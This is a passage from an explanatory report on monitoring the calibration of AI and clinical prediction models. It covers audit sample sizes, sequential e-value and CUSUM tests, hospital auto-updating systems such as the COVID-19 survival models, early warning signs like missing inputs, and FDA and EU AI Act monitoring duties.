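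Grading errors also distort measured calibration. Suppose 80% of answers are right, and an AI judge grades 10% of right answers as wrong and 10% of wrong answers as right. Measured accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%, so a perfectly calibrated system seems six points overconfident. Experts could regrade a few hundred of the answers to estimate the judge's error rates and correct the measured accuracy.

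### A monitoring routine

A company or hospital could monitor calibration in the following steps:

1. Log every prediction with its date, its raw and corrected confidence, the versions of the model, instructions and calibration map, the type of case and any missing inputs. Also log what people did in response.
2. Grade a random sample under fixed rules, and record when each outcome became known.
3. At regular intervals, use recent outcomes to calculate the observed-to-expected ratio, the intercept with the slope held at 1, the slope, and the observed-to-expected ratio in each important subgroup.
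4. Raise an alarm if a figure is off by more than chance would explain and by enough to affect decisions.
5. Look for the cause before changing the model.

The subgroup ratios can reveal errors that cancel out in the overall average. For AI confidence, the event is a correct answer, so a ratio below 1 means overconfidence.

Suppose a company audits answers its system gave with 80% confidence and finds that 74% are correct. How worrying this is depends on the number of answers audited, n. If the 80% confidence is right, the measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/n).

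| | 50 audited answers | 400 audited answers |
|---|---|---|
| Expected correct | 40 | 320 |
| Observed correct | 37 | 296 |
| Standard error | 5.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Shortfall in standard errors | 1.1 | 3.0 |

A calibrated system would often do this badly by chance on 50 answers, but on 400 it would do so only about once in 700 audits. The observed-to-expected ratio is 0.925 in both cases, so a company that set its alarm at the same ratio whatever the number of answers would overreact to small samples.

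For a gap to equal three standard errors, a company needs 9 × 0.8 × 0.2/gap² answers, or 100 for a gap of 12 points, 400 for six points and 1,600 for three. Chance makes the measured gap smaller than the true one about half the time, so the company needs more than 400 answers to be fairly sure of detecting a six-point gap.

Checking calibration within subgroups requires a large enough sample from each. Dividing 400 answers equally among eight subjects leaves 50 per subject, too few to detect a six-point gap in any one. Testing all eight at the usual 5% level also gives a 34% chance of at least one false alarm. A sensible compromise is to choose a few important groups in advance and audit more answers from them. Even this may be unusual in medicine. *Emerging algorithmic bias*, a study of surgical risk models over ten years, monitored and updated the models for the whole patient population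 because that reflects current practice.

A longer window, the stretch of recent outcomes used for each calculation, reduces noise but takes longer to show a change. Suppose a company grades 20 answers a day and uses the latest 400. If accuracy suddenly falls from 80% to 60%, average accuracy over the window drops by one percentage point a day and takes six days to reach 74%. A window of 100 answers would reach 74% in two days, but its standard error is twice as large. Using both would help the company catch sudden failures as well as slow drift. A new model version should start a new window.

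After an alarm, the company can start with the easiest checks: whether the supplier changed the model, whether an input stopped arriving and whether the graders changed their rules. It can then grade a fresh sample. If the gap remains, the company can decide whether to update the intercept, the slope or more based on how many new outcomes it has. In the meantime, it can send more answers to human reviewers or stop displaying the confidence.

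### Repeated checks and false alarms

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in one check out of 20. If a company tests each day's outcomes separately, the chance of at least one false alarm passes 50% after 14 days. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) warns that someone who checks daily in this way will almost certainly see false alarms within a year, even if calibration never changes.

Statisticians have therefore developed tests that people can check as often as they like. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, use e-values, which are easiest to understand as bets against the system. Start with a stake of 1. For each audited answer given at 80% confidence, multiply the stake by

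0.74/0.80 = 0.925 if the answer is right, and 0.26/0.20 = 1.3 if it is wrong.

If 80% of answers really are right, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.925 + 0.2 × 1.3 = 1, so the bet makes no money on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the stake has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the monitoring lasts. Raising an alarm at 20 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%.

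In the earlier example, the stake is 1.7 after 50 answers with 37 right, but 67 after 400 answers with 296 right. If true accuracy is 74%, the stake takes about 285 answers on average to reach 20. Whoever runs the test chooses the 74% in the multipliers before seeing the outcomes, based on the size of error they want to detect. A smaller error would take more answers to detect.

This test is slow to raise an alarm after a long period of good calibration, because the stake shrinks during that period. After 1,000 answers with 80% accuracy, a drop to 74% would need to last for about 940 answers to bring the stake back to 1. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart avoids this delay by adding up the logarithms of the same multipliers and never letting the total fall below zero. However, it will give a false alarm if it runs for long enough. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) uses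 such a chart to look for an intercept and a slope that the user considers important to detect quickly.

Other tests separate the two kinds of error. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) monitors only the calibration slope of models that predict which borrowers will default. Its alarm should respond to a change in how strongly a model's score separates safe borrowers from risky ones, but not to a recession that raises every borrower's odds of default by the same factor.

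Delayed outcomes complicate these tests. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that multiplying e-values no longer limits false alarms when forecasters must issue new forecasts before learning the outcomes of earlier ones. It describes two fixes, a stricter rule for when to stop and a correction to each e-value. A monitor for a ten-year risk score would need one of these fixes.

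### Automatic monitors in hospitals

Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of calibration drift in clinical prediction models to inform model updating*, built a system that keeps a running calibration curve and adjusts it slightly after every outcome, so it doesn't need a fixed window. For example, if the curve shows an estimated risk of 25% for patients with a predicted risk of 30%, and such a patient has the event, the curve moves up slightly around the 30% prediction.

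For each patient, the system records the distance between the predicted risk and the curve, which is five percentage points here. It keeps a window of these distances and repeatedly splits it into an older and a newer part. If the newer distances are larger by more than chance would explain, the system raises an alarm and discards the older part. The window therefore grows while calibration is stable and shrinks after a change. Hospital staff can then update the model with the remaining data, which is mostly from after the change. A team at Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) presents this as an alternative to updating on a fixed schedule, which research has found inefficient and sometimes harmful.

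*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (2022) describes a simpler system for patients with COVID-19. Levy, Coppa and colleagues built models on patients admitted to New York hospitals in March and April 2020, then applied them to 25,677 later patients, up to April 2022. After every 500 new patients, the system checked calibration on the latest 2,000. If the average distance between predicted and observed survival was more than three percentage points, it updated the model.

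Three points was a reasonable threshold because chance alone would rarely produce an average error that large. With 2,000 patients and 89% survival, the standard error of the survival rate is about 0.7 points. The table gives the average error over the whole period, in percentage points.

| Model | Never updated | Intercept updated | Intercept and slope updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwell survival calculator | 11.9 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
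| Logistic regression | 11.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Boosted decision trees | 10.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Survival rose from 77% among the original patients to 89% among the later ones. This 12-point increase nearly equals the error of the models that were never updated, which explains why a new intercept corrected most of that error. The calculator's AUROC fell only from 0.77 to 0.76.

Levy and colleagues made the system wait 28 days for each patient's outcome before using it. They criticise the lung-transplant study by Schnellinger and colleagues for leaving out such a delay, which they found made results too optimistic. Their own system ran on stored records, though, and they chose the window and threshold by trying many combinations. If they did this on the same patients, their results may also be slightly too optimistic. Their outcome, death, was also easy to observe because hospitals know which patients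 died. The models may still have influenced survival, because staff used the calculator when planning care.

Updating a model and monitoring it can interfere with each other. In a 2022 study, Feng and colleagues simulated a change in patients' risks and found that alarms came later when the model was also being retrained, and sometimes never came because retraining had already repaired the calibration. They recommend using separate patients for updating and monitoring, since a model's fit to the patients it has just learned from is a poor test of its calibration.

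They then applied their CUSUM monitor to a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using the records of 2,434 patients. The monitor raised an alarm in late 2020, although its chart had begun to rise in May. The hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and COVID-19 had affected patients' health. The alarm couldn't show which of these was responsible. A version of the model that retrained every ten patients set off no alarm, but its monitoring began only in October 2020, after the apparent change.

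### Warning signs that arrive before outcomes

Missing inputs and late data are visible as soon as a model makes a prediction. Kopanitsa tested whether they could signal calibration loss in the four hospital systems. The table shows each indicator's association with the calibration slope. A negative number means the slope was lower in months when the indicator was higher, and numbers further from zero mean a stronger association.

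| Indicator | System A | System B | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Late data | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| Change in which inputs were available | −0.22 | −0.34 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Change in outcome rate | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Change in patient demographics | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Missing inputs had a stronger association than either measure of population change in all four systems. In systems A and B, the inputs that went missing more often included recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes from nurses and doctors. A sepsis model that runs before the blood results arrive has less information, so its predictions may well be too extreme.

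The results don't prove that missing inputs caused the loss of calibration. A reorganised ward might both delay its paperwork and treat patients differently. Demographics may have mattered little only because they hardly changed. Kopanitsa reports that the warning signs appeared before or alongside the decline in calibration. Even signs that appear alongside it are useful, because staff can see them weeks before the outcomes are known.

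These signals can't replace outcomes, however. When surgery improves, as it did in the EuroSCORE years, predictions can get steadily worse even though every input arrives complete and on time. Kopanitsa therefore recommends using the signals to start an investigation, then measuring calibration when the outcomes arrive.

An AI developer could track similar signals, such as failed searches, documents cut off for length and tools that time out. A system that answers questions from a company's files is likely to be less accurate when it can't open them, and its confidence may not fall enough to match. The developer could also track the distribution of confidence. If the share of answers with confidence above 90% jumps overnight, something has changed, but the developer can only find out whether accuracy rose too by grading answers.

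### Who must monitor and who does

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical AI as devices, and significant changes to a device normally need a new review. The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalised in December 2024, lets manufacturers get planned changes approved in advance. The manufacturer describes the changes, the tests each must pass and the risks. Such a plan could include a rule for recalibrating a score when a monitor raises an alarm. The guidance doesn't set a limit on calibration error.

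The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime, following a written plan. The Act's article on this monitoring doesn't mention calibration. Organisations that use these systems must also monitor them and report serious risks. High-risk systems include many medical devices but not most general-purpose chatbots. The duties were originally due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and a year later for medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

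Van Amsterdam and colleagues object that the FDA's earlier principles and a 2023 paper from the European Medicines Agency focus on predictive performance. A hospital could follow both and still miss a model that harms patients while predicting their outcomes well. The researchers want monitoring to include treatment decisions and patients' health. Balcarcel and colleagues add that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting standard for prediction models, doesn't require researchers to report how a model's predictions and the resulting treatment might affect its later performance.

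Monitoring practice is hard to judge from publications. Kopanitsa notes that most studies of deployed clinical AI measure performance at isolated times, so they can't show when a decline began. AI companies publish system cards with new models, describing their abilities and safety tests, but no system card from 2026 appears to report how often answers at a given confidence were correct in customers' real use. Companies may measure this privately, but customers can't rely on results they haven't seen.

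Neither the supplier nor the customer can easily monitor calibration alone, because the supplier rarely learns whether an answer was right and the customer may not know when the model has changed. Kopanitsa similarly argues that in hospitals, responsibility has to extend beyond the developers to clinical managers and IT staff. A contract could require the supplier to announce every new version and the customer to share its audit results.
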